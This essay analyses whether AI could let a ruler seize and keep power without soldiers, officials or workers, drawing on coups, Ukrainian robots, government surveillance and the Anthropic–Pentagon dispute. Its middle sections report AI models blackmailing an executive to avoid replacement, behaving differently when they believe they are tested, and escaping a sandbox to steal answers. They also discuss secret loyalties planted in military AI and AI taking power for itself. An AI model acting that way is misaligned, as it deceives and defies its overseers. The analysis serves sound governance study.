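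A rival government is harder to ignore because it gives soldiers and officials somebody else to obey. The German cabinet stayed free because it left Berlin minutes before the brigade arrived, and Yeltsin stayed free because nobody ordered his arrest. AI might have helped the plotters more by planning the arrest of these leaders than by replacing any number of clerks. But arresting the leaders may not be enough. Myanmar's army detained both the president and Aung San Suu Kyi, along with many of their colleagues, before dawn on the first day. By 5 February, elected members of parliament who were still free had formed a committee to represent the overthrown government.

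## Whether an automated force would stay loyal to its new ruler

Damiba of Burkina Faso lost power to officers in his own junta. Fewer than a third of coup-installed rulers have fallen to counter-coups, mostly staged by people with troops of their own. A ruler with an army of machines would have no such officers to fear. But other people would still build, maintain and help command the machines, and one of them might turn the machines on the ruler. AI would therefore probably do more to change who can stage a counter-coup than to prevent one. Plotters would need access to the systems that command the force, but very few allies.

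### Watching subordinates or replacing them

Dictators have trouble finding people who are both loyal and able. A general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so many dictators appoint mediocre people who owe them everything, and govern badly as a result. In *The AI Autocrat*, political scientist Gunitsky and security technologist Schneier (2026) argue that AI lets autocrats get around this problem by watching their subordinates more closely or replacing them. Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that either will free rulers from people who might betray them.

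China has tried monitoring its officials more closely with a system called Zero Trust. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky (2026) in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Officials objected, and local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls such swings between strict and lax surveillance "threshold whiplash" and uses China as its example.

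Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects surveillance to work better than this. Nagawa writes that officials who stall, leak or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy from within, and that AI will help autocrats root them out. The Chinese case is only partial evidence against this view, because local governments gave way to officials they still needed. A ruler who could replace those officials would have less reason to give way. But Zero Trust looked for corruption, which leaves a trail of payments and property, while an officer who is only thinking about a coup leaves much less to find.

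Replacing people with AI goes further. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state television channel, walked onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. AI-generated presenters will not protest like this. The head of the Russian network RT has since said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and that nobody will arrest them or search their homes.

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them. The ruler cannot judge this work, so after automating, the ruler depends on a few people who are harder to check instead of many who are unreliable. Gunitsky and Schneier call these few "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later auctioned the empire. The engineers can decide which threats the ruler hears about and whom the police arrest.

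Engineers could also help a counter-coup without commanding any weapons. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would learn of such a march from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera images. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours. As Gunitsky points out, the Praetorian Guard got rid of Nero simply by deserting him for a rival.

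Russia's treatment of its computer specialists suggests how much such people can ask for. Many began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the government responded with tax exemptions for their firms, cheap mortgages and deferments from conscription. It could not know which of them it would need, nor train replacements quickly, so it tried to keep them all. In selectorate theory, a ruler rewards only the members of the winning coalition. A ruler who needs five engineers but has to keep 50,000 specialists content gets less benefit from a small coalition than the theory predicts.

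This objection depends on AI continuing to need human engineers. Gunitsky thinks it will for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him the opposite. Engineers work mainly with code and data, so AI may replace them well before it replaces infantry. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, the company head replaces the researchers first. A ruler with no engineers would have no praetorians in Gunitsky and Schneier's sense. But the ruler would then rely on one AI system to report whether another was loyal, and that report would be at least as hard for the ruler to check as the engineers' work.

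Most autocracies cannot build frontier AI, so the AI guarding their rulers would be foreign. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the large data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building with OpenAI. Rulers have often preferred foreign guards, who have little prospect of ruling the country themselves. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts. A foreign AI company probably has little prospect of ruling either, but it can cut off its service. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A plotter in a country that depended on such models could have acted during those weeks.

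### What tests show about refusal and obedience

An AI system could refuse a usurper's unlawful orders, as human soldiers sometimes do. It could also disobey orders of any kind, lawful or not, through error or because it was pursuing a different goal. People who fear a coup would welcome the refusal of unlawful orders, but an army that disobeys unpredictably is dangerous to everyone.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published by Nils Köbis and colleagues in 2025, gives some evidence that an automated force might refuse orders less often than a human one. In part of the study, people earned more money if an agent reported higher die rolls on their behalf, and they could instruct the agent to report honestly or to cheat. The agent was either another person or a language model. The models were far more likely than the people to obey an instruction to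 cheat as much as possible. Explicitly prohibiting that particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The stakes were small, however, and a model that lies about dice could still refuse to fire on a crowd. The models tested were also from 2024 or earlier.

Other tests show models acting against the people they work for. In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

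A new ruler who intends to retrain or replace the army's AI is in a similar position to that executive. Testing the AI's loyalty first might not be enough, because a model that passes the test may behave differently during an actual coup. In a further experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

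Models have also pursued assigned goals in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, and confined them to a system without internet access. According to Barath Raghavan and Schneier, a model escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers to the test. It was doing what the test rewarded, not serving a rival of OpenAI. Similarly, an automated force ordered to prevent unrest in the capital might use methods its ruler didn't want.

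The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, had a comparable incident that month. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm from this. It then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when the institute asked it separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

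This incident involved software, not weapons, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. An army would probably remove some safeguards too, since its systems have to do harm on command. The difference between what the model said and what it did is therefore the finding most relevant to military use, because neither a parliament nor a dictator could learn how an automated force would behave by asking it.

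An automated force could also fail its ruler in smaller ways. If, for example, 1,000 units held towns for a new ruler and each had a 5 per cent chance of cheating on its task, about 50 would cheat. A cheating unit might report a town as secure without patrolling it. That would weaken the ruler's hold but would not hand the town to a particular challenger.

The cheating might not be spread so evenly. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices in similar circumstances, so a situation that confused one unit might confuse all of them. Human officers' choices vary more. Military systems also have to work in places unlike those where their developers tested them, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that performance may degrade there. A coup would be especially unfamiliar. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds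 that armies most need autonomy where communications fail, and no human can step in there when a system goes wrong.

No model in these tests was given command of weapons or ordered to help overthrow a government. The results are stronger evidence that current systems are unreliable than that they would side with the law or a rival.

### Rules about whom AI should obey

Developers can also try to decide in advance what their models will refuse. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and act, contains a short list of absolute prohibitions. One forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the economy or the armed forces. Claude must refuse even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning starts from Davidson and colleagues' first premise, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to help prevent such seizures,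 as people's refusals used to.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 with a different emphasis. According to *THE Journal*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

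The two companies are worried about different things. Microsoft's ranking, which puts human control first, protects well against a system like the one that broke into Hugging Face, because such a system should have stopped even if it meant failing the test. The ranking alone, however, does not settle what a model should do when the humans in control are the plotters. Anthropic's prohibition deals with that case directly, but it requires the model to judge who is legitimate. During a constitutional crisis, a model might wrongly refuse a lawful government or be fooled by an unlawful one.

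The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist shutdown or retraining, even when it refuses an order. A ruler whose AI refused to help could therefore switch it off and install a more obedient one, if the ruler controlled the computers and had people who could do the work. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company trains some specialised ones that do not fully fit it. A built-in refusal would be most useful in the first hours of a coup, before the plotters could replace the system, and would be much less of a threat to a ruler who had held power for a year.

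### A single point of command

A perfectly obedient army would create its own problem. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes an army as a network in which each level turns the orders it receives into more detailed ones. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer particular ships and engage particular targets. The network works because people at lower levels obey, but they also have a little independence and can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it as plainly unlawful.

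This independence has also mattered outside coups. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system detected an apparent American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not alert his superiors.

Torges expects automation to remove this independence from the bottom up. The US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones would fly under the direction of one crewed aircraft, replacing human pilots who might have hesitated. Next, a lead drone would take a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divide the work among the others. Higher levels of command could follow until one person commanded the whole force. A corrupted order from the top would then reach every unit without passing through anyone who might object.

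The danger begins well before that. Torges argues that it depends on how few people or AI systems control a decisive share of the force. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones, and a tenth of them would be enough for a coup, as in Davidson's example. If 500 officers command 20 drones each, a plotter has to win over 50 officers. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the plotter has about an 8 per cent chance of recruiting all 50 without being reported. If five AI coordinators command 2,000 drones each, the plotter needs only one of them and may not have to approach anybody.

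The plotter would have no undecided commanders to persuade. Other people might not notice the counter-coup, because after gaining control of the force, the plotter could leave the ruler in office and give instructions secretly.

Armies may build such systems despite the risk. Torges points out that machines do not tire, and that a country may feel compelled to automate its forces if an adversary has done so. A usurper who took over the army would then inherit these systems.

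### Who could take the command point

An insider would find it easiest to take control of the force. A defence minister with authority to command in the ruler's absence, or an aide who handles the ruler's communications, could give orders that the machines accepted as genuine. A ruler could reduce the danger by delegating nothing, but then the force would have no commander whenever the ruler was asleep, ill or out of contact.

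Plotters could also capture the ruler. The Soviet committee that detained Gorbachev in 1991 still needed the troops in Moscow to obey it. If a force obeyed only one person, a few captors could paralyse it by holding that person, and could command it if the ruler gave in to threats. Machines could guard the ruler against strangers, but relatives, doctors and close advisers need to come near.

Developers and maintainers might also change a system openly during routine work, or they might have given it a secret loyalty before the ruler took power. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the think tank IAPS lists hidden tampering as one way an adversary could make military AI act against its operators' intent. The adversary could be a foreign state, a supplier or one of the ruler's own partners. An engineer who helped make the army loyal to one person would know that it was possible, so the ruler would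 have reason to wonder whether the engineer had also made it secretly loyal to someone else.

Secret loyalties that are hard to detect help plotters seize power, but they also leave the new ruler unsure whether anyone else has done the same. Better detection would let the new ruler check the army and be fairly safe, but it would also have let the previous government find the plot and stop the coup. Plotters who rely on secret loyalties therefore do best when they can detect what others cannot. They might have this advantage if they had exclusive access to the best AI, and would lose it if that access ended. A head of government who demanded open obedience from the army's AI would not face this trade-off, because good detection would only help them.

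A foreign intelligence service or a group of exiles might break into the command system from abroad, without holding any position in the regime. They would be less likely than an insider to understand the system, but the ruler could not arrest them beforehand. An intruder who could disable the force but not direct it would still give someone else a chance to challenge the ruler.

Torges also considers AI systems that turn on their commanders for reasons of their own. If these systems took power for themselves, the ruler would lose power without a counter-coup by any human group. The ruler may have made this easier, because someone who seizes power with AI against the wishes of most people cannot readily ask them to help keep the AI under control.

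### Three safeguards and what they cost a ruler

Nuclear weapons also give a few people control of overwhelming force, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from how states manage them.

Torges calls the first integrity of command, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography can prove who sent an order, and engineers can make the systems that carry it harder to break into. These measures are the best protection against intruders and impostors, but they don't protect against an insider whose authority is real or someone who forces the ruler to give the order. Engineers also have to install them, so a new ruler has to trust those engineers at least until they finish.

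Containment limits how much of the force anyone can turn by compromising one part. A ruler might divide the army into ten separate systems with different software. If each system had an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the ruler would have an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one, but only about a one in 80 million chance of losing a majority. Under a single system with the same 2 per cent risk, that would be the chance of losing the whole army. Dividing the army would achieve very little if all ten systems contained the same flaw, which is why Torges also wants to avoid shared vulnerabilities.

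However, a plotter may not need a majority of the force. In Davidson's example a tenth is enough, and an 18 per cent chance of losing a tenth would then be worse for the ruler than a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. Limiting the loss to one system protects the ruler only if the other nine will fight the compromised one. They would need to be able to tell which side was legitimate, and a plotter might try to deceive them.

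Dividing the force also means the ruler must trust more people. Ten systems with different software may need ten maintenance teams. If each system also had its own human commander, the ruler would again depend on generals. The ruler could command all ten systems personally, but then anyone who captured the ruler or took over the ruler's authority would command all ten.

The third safeguard, soundness of command, is a check on whether the order itself is acceptable. It could require more than one party to agree before the force can act, or allow systems lower down to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to resist this safeguard because it limits them, but to welcome the first two, which protect their control. US nuclear practice fits that expectation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes US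 doctrine, which defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Elaborate procedures verify that an order comes from the president, but no second official has to agree with it.

| Route to a counter-coup | Allies needed inside the regime | Safeguard that helps most | Cost to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider uses genuine authority | Few or none | Approval by several people | Loss of sole control |
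| Plotters capture the ruler | A few people close to the ruler | Approval by several people | Loss of sole control |
| A developer or maintainer changes the system | Few or none | Containment | More teams to trust |
| An outsider breaks in | None | Integrity of command | Little, once engineers have installed it |

A new ruler who followed these incentives would adopt the first two safeguards and refuse the third. This arrangement would best support the single-step claim, because outsiders could not easily break in, a single corrupted part could not easily defeat the rest, and nobody would have a right to object to the ruler's orders. But the ruler would still be exposed to trusted insiders and to capture, which only the third safeguard addresses.

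### Requiring several people to approve an order

Suppose the ruler and four colleagues each hold a key, and any three keys can command the force. A kidnapper who captures the ruler gets only one key, and an aide who steals a key cannot act alone. But the ruler now needs two colleagues to agree to every important order, and any three of the four colleagues can order the machines to arrest the ruler. In the terms of selectorate theory, the ruler again has a winning coalition, with two members instead of several hundred.

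The ruler could require that one of the three keys always be the ruler's own. The colleagues could then not turn the force on the ruler, but three of them could still refuse to let the ruler use it. That might be enough if an assassin, a crowd or a small guard loyal to the colleagues then removed the ruler. The rule also again gives rivals a reason to capture the ruler, since nobody can defend the regime without the ruler's key.

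The ruler's risks depend on how many keys are needed. If all five were needed, no group of colleagues could use the machines to overthrow the ruler, but any one of them could disarm the regime by refusing or dying. If two were enough, the force would nearly always be available, but any two colleagues who trusted each other could stage a counter-coup. No number of keys protects the ruler from both seizure and obstruction by colleagues.

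Who appoints and dismisses the key-holders also matters. A ruler who could dismiss them at will could keep replacing them until two agreed, so needing their approval would be little restraint. If the ruler could not dismiss them, they could demand a share of power in return for their approval, much as the officers in a junta do. Soundness of command restrains a ruler only to the extent that it makes the ruler depend on other people, and AI was supposed to end that dependence.

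Even independent key-holders would need to understand what they were approving. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a twelve-hour shift, that would leave 43 seconds for each. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, likewise argues that having a human in the decision process does not remove the dangers of AI weapons. Approval would be a more serious check on a few large decisions, such as whether to send the force into the capital, as long as the key-holders did not depend on the ruler's own AI for information about what was happening there.

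A ruler who controls the legislature can get around machines that refuse illegal orders by changing the law, and one who controls the developers can change the machines. If the ruler could do neither, the judges who interpreted the law or the engineers who maintained the refusals would have the same kind of power as key-holders, so checking the ruler would still depend on a coalition.

How long a new ruler stays exposed depends on how well they had secured the automated force before the seizure. A head of government who had spent years automating the army could have tested its systems, divided them and cancelled other people's access while still in lawful office. A company head with a secretly loyal army would have had to leave the official chain of command intact to avoid discovery, and would have to dismantle it after the seizure. Plotters who hacked the army would be in the weakest position,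 because other people could use the same flaw until somebody fixed it.

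## How far soldiers, officials and workers have been replaced

As of late 2026, every army still depends on people, so no ruler yet has to keep a fully automated army loyal. Replacement has gone much further in some kinds of work than in others. The best AI model now completes about two-fifths of the real freelance projects in one test, while most robots on the front line in Ukraine still need a constant link to a human operator.

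### Soldiers

Ukraine turned to robots because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold its front line. Much of the ground robots' work is carrying supplies in and wounded soldiers out. They carried out 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026).

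Robots have also attacked with no soldiers beside them. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an assault near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which armed ground vehicles and drones overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. More recently, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines, but Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

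These attacks kept soldiers off the battlefield but still needed them elsewhere. Soldiers piloted the machines at Lyptsi. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) shows a machine-gun robot whose operator controls it with a tablet from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away. If plotters wanted 300 such robots to take a capital, and each needed one operator and one other person to supply and repair it, they would have to recruit 600 people. That is more than the KGB's Alpha Group, which had about 500 commandos in 1991. The operators would be safer than commandos and further from the crowd, which might make them more willing to fire. But any of them could still refuse or reveal the plot.

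Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's wireless signals, so some of their drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which limits where they can go. Fully autonomous drones need no link. Severini reports that both sides have fielded them and that they have killed soldiers, but that full autonomy has only begun to affect strategy. A drone that finds and hits a target by itself does one part of a soldier's job. To replace soldiers, a new ruler would also need machines that could search a ministry and guard the people inside it.

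War also destroys robots quickly. One Ukrainian commander said that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of small attack drones and mines, according to *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026). If robots lasted only that long everywhere, August's missions would have used up 6,300 to 8,400 of them, compared with about 1,700 to 2,100 at the old rate. A ruler fighting rebels who have drones, as Myanmar's do, might lose robots at a similar rate. Robots facing an unarmed crowd in the capital would last much longer.

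Ground robots do not replace every older vehicle either. A Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armoured vehicles says that robots only complement the armour (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). Ukraine still has 80 per cent fewer armoured vehicles for medical evacuation than it needs.

The United States has prominently used AI for choosing targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, its forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude. Maven analysed classified data to suggest and rank targets in real time, according to McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Fox News reported that the US military said humans made the final decisions, and Scientific American pointed out that Claude could summarise information but couldn't "pull a trigger". Maven does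 the desk work of intelligence analysts and staff officers, so even in an army, AI that works with documents and images can arrive well before a robot that replaces an infantryman.

### Officials

Some of the best-documented government systems watch and sort people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six of them in *From Democracies to Autocracies*: a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system for checking welfare claims, a policing platform in China, a face-recognition system in Russia, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to select people as targets. They observe that AI greatly reduces the labour needed to watch a population. A ruler could therefore keep track of more people with fewer police.

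Sania and colleagues found the same dangerous features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. Governments reused ordinary administrative data for law enforcement or political punishment. Staff often failed to follow the rules for checking the AI's recommendations, so there was little human oversight in practice.

This weak checking may matter to a usurper almost as much as job cuts. Officials who approve whatever the system recommends keep their jobs but no longer obstruct orders. They could start refusing again if a coup alarmed them enough, as many of Myanmar's civil servants did. A ruler could not know beforehand how many would. None of the six systems could run a ministry without them. A camera van can recognise a face, but police officers still have to make the arrest and may refuse.

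General-purpose AI comes closer to replacing officials, though governments have been slow to let it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, interviewed US officials who use GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. One pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The same official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the AI to an inbox. Another has told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

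One official's estimate is weak evidence, but it illustrates how faster office work could help a ruler. If AI made half of a ministry's work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the ministry would need about 54 per cent of its former labour. About 540 officials could then do the work of 1,000, and a ruler could dismiss the 460 least trusted without losing output.

Even by the National Unity Government's high count, only about 41 per cent of Myanmar's civil servants were on strike. A ministry automated to this degree could have kept running without that share of its desk workers. But each of the 540 who remained would be harder to replace than before, and the ministry would stop if they all walked out together.

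### Workers

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the most direct measure of this kind of work in *Remote Labor Index*. AI agents attempt real projects that freelancers were paid to do, and evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent.

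An AI that scores 41.3 per cent could not replace 41.3 per cent of workers, because people would have to find its failures and redo them. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, then for every 100 hours of work people would spend 10 hours checking and 58.7 hours redoing failed projects, which saves about 31 hours. The saving would be about 11 hours at GPT-6 Astra's score and 80 hours at a score of 90 per cent. At the October 2025 score of 2.5 per cent, using AI would have taken longer than doing everything by hand.

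On these assumptions, the best agents have gone in 13 months from adding to the labour overall to saving perhaps a third of it. Much government paperwork is more repetitive than a freelance commission, so AI may already do more of it than the index suggests. But a ministry's tasks depend on one another, and a mistake in a payroll or tax register can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

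The index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so it excludes the electricians, dockers and train drivers whose strikes have brought down or weakened new rulers. The Ukrainian missions are better evidence about physical work. They show that large numbers of machines can carry loads over dangerous ground, mostly with people guiding them. Factories have used robots for decades, but mainly for repeated movements in places laid out for the purpose. To keep a power station running during a strike, a ruler would need a great many machines that could find and repair faults nobody had planned for.

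### When a supplier refuses

Severini argues that automation moves power from citizens to the companies that make the machines. If so, a company might be able to refuse a government, as soldiers and officials have done. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much such a refusal could achieve. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of AI-driven power concentration.

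US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law.

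On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and bar it from working with the department or its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

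The armed forces could not stop so quickly, and they went on using Claude in the war with Iran. The Pentagon had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews, according to Scientific American. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven's users had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In early October Prensa Libre carried a BBC report, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

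The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear that case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the request.

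Anthropic was able to refuse, and the government never carried out its threat to compel it. But the armed forces could still get AI, because other companies were willing to supply it. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, Palantir took over the work, and the programme grew from $70 million to $1.5 billion. Elon Musk had more leverage when he denied Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellites in the waters around Crimea, presumably because Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

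Companies that refused together would be much harder to replace. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's model took over some of Claude's work. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Davidson and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers, but no single company could then prevent a coup by withdrawing.

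Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than they might appear, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, so a plotter inside the government could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing. Refusals built into the model can have more immediate effects. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

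The think tank AFPI, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not expect a "private veto over lawful operations" once the armed forces depend on it. This argument is persuasive when an accountable government is acting lawfully, but during an executive coup the plotters would decide what counts as lawful. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would bar the government from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would make refusal less risky for companies, but no more effective.

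Replacing Claude took just over seven months, only about a month less than Damiba's entire rule in Burkina Faso. In this case nobody was attempting a coup, and the government could wait. A new ruler who lost an AI supplier on the first day might fall before finding another, unless the ruler already had working copies of the model.

### What the order means for coups

AI is replacing office work first. Soldiering and manual work are well behind, and both still need large numbers of people. A group that wants to consolidate power with AI alone would have to replace both officials and workers, so the timing depends on whichever is replaced more slowly. Fast progress in ministries therefore does not bring consolidation without human help much closer, but it does change who could use AI for a coup in the meantime.

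Heads of government gain the most from this order. They can use AI in the ministries they already run to monitor officials, do the work of those who resign, and reduce the number of officials whose cooperation they need. They also influence which AI the state uses. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, and in February Trump removed a supplier from the whole federal government with a post on social media. Officers planning a coup cannot use AI in the ministries or influence which AI the state uses until they have taken power.

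While AI can do only office work, an executive who broke with the constitution would still depend on soldiers and workers. Such AI would not have helped Mamadou Dia much in Senegal in 1962, because he lacked support in the army. But officials often resist this kind of coup quietly and legally from inside the ministries, and AI could make that harder, leaving the outcome to generals and unions.

Military plotters gain less, because AI that can run a tax office does not help them capture it, though it might help them govern afterwards. Unlike Kapp, a general who captured an automated ministry might find it still working normally. But the systems would have to accept the general's orders, and the supplier would have to keep them running. If one company ran the AI for most ministries from its own data centres, it could halt the administration within minutes, something Myanmar's civil servants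 only partly achieved after weeks of organising. Automating the ministries could therefore make a military coup easier to stop, provided the company was willing to act and the plotters had no copies of its models.

| What AI can replace | A head of government who breaks the constitution | Officers who seize the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Most officials | Ministries keep working, but soldiers or strikers can still defeat the coup | They need troops to win, and then need the ministries' AI to obey them |
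| Officials, and enough soldiers to hold the capital | The army's refusal matters less, but strikes and resistance in the provinces still matter | They need few troops, but could then face the same strikes as Kapp |
| Officials, manual workers, and soldiers across the country | Nobody's refusal at home matters, if the AI stays loyal | The same, if they can take control of the AI |

In late 2026 no government has fully reached even the first row. The leading AI countries are moving towards it.

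The capability in the second row could still arrive sooner than progress in replacing infantry suggests. Taking a capital, as in Moscow in 1991, might need only a few hundred autonomous robots, while defending a front line uses up thousands. If such robots appeared before AI could reliably run a ministry, the tools for seizing power would come first after all.

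## Whether rival holders of frontier AI could stop consolidation

Plotters who took a capital with a few hundred robots would then have to control the rest of the country, where other organisations might have AI about as good as theirs. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep each other in check. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough in capability to make this a serious objection to the claim that advanced AI merges seizure, consolidation and entrenchment into one step.

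### What a rival could do after a seizure

To stop consolidation, a rival would first have to keep its computers running. Data centres are large buildings at known addresses, and they need a constant supply of electricity. Soldiers could occupy one, and a grid operator who obeyed the new rulers could cut its power. The rival would also need its staff, including the people with the passwords. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament building because nobody had ordered his arrest, but plotters with good AI advice would probably arrest the heads of rival AI companies.

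If the rival survived the first night, it could start by exposing what the usurpers had done. Its AI could compare their announcements with satellite images and reports from the provinces to work out which army units had really joined them. An officer who would desert the government once he put the plotters' chances of success above 55 per cent might return to it if this evidence lowered his estimate from 70 per cent to 50. Exposure takes little computing power, but it needs a working channel to the officers and a messenger they believe. A company that competes with the usurper has a motive to lie, so a judge or a legislator would make a better messenger. Exposure would do the most damage to a coup that relied on an AI adviser to deceive officers, and the least to a president who had automated the army openly.

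The rival could also defend the networks of ministries, banks and regional governments that had not yet submitted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. That work took months, but a rival might have only days to secure these networks.

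Defenders can get some help from a weaker model. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, who opposes making dangerous models freely downloadable, replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

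This kind of defence also needs legal authorisation. A company that enters a ministry's network uninvited is probably breaking the law under both the old government and the new one. Someone with authority must ask for help, and the company's engineers must be confident that the person still has it. A contract signed before the coup would save time.

A rival whose models the government already used could also withdraw them, perhaps from the tax office but not the hospitals. This would achieve little against a usurper who could replace those models with their own frontier AI.

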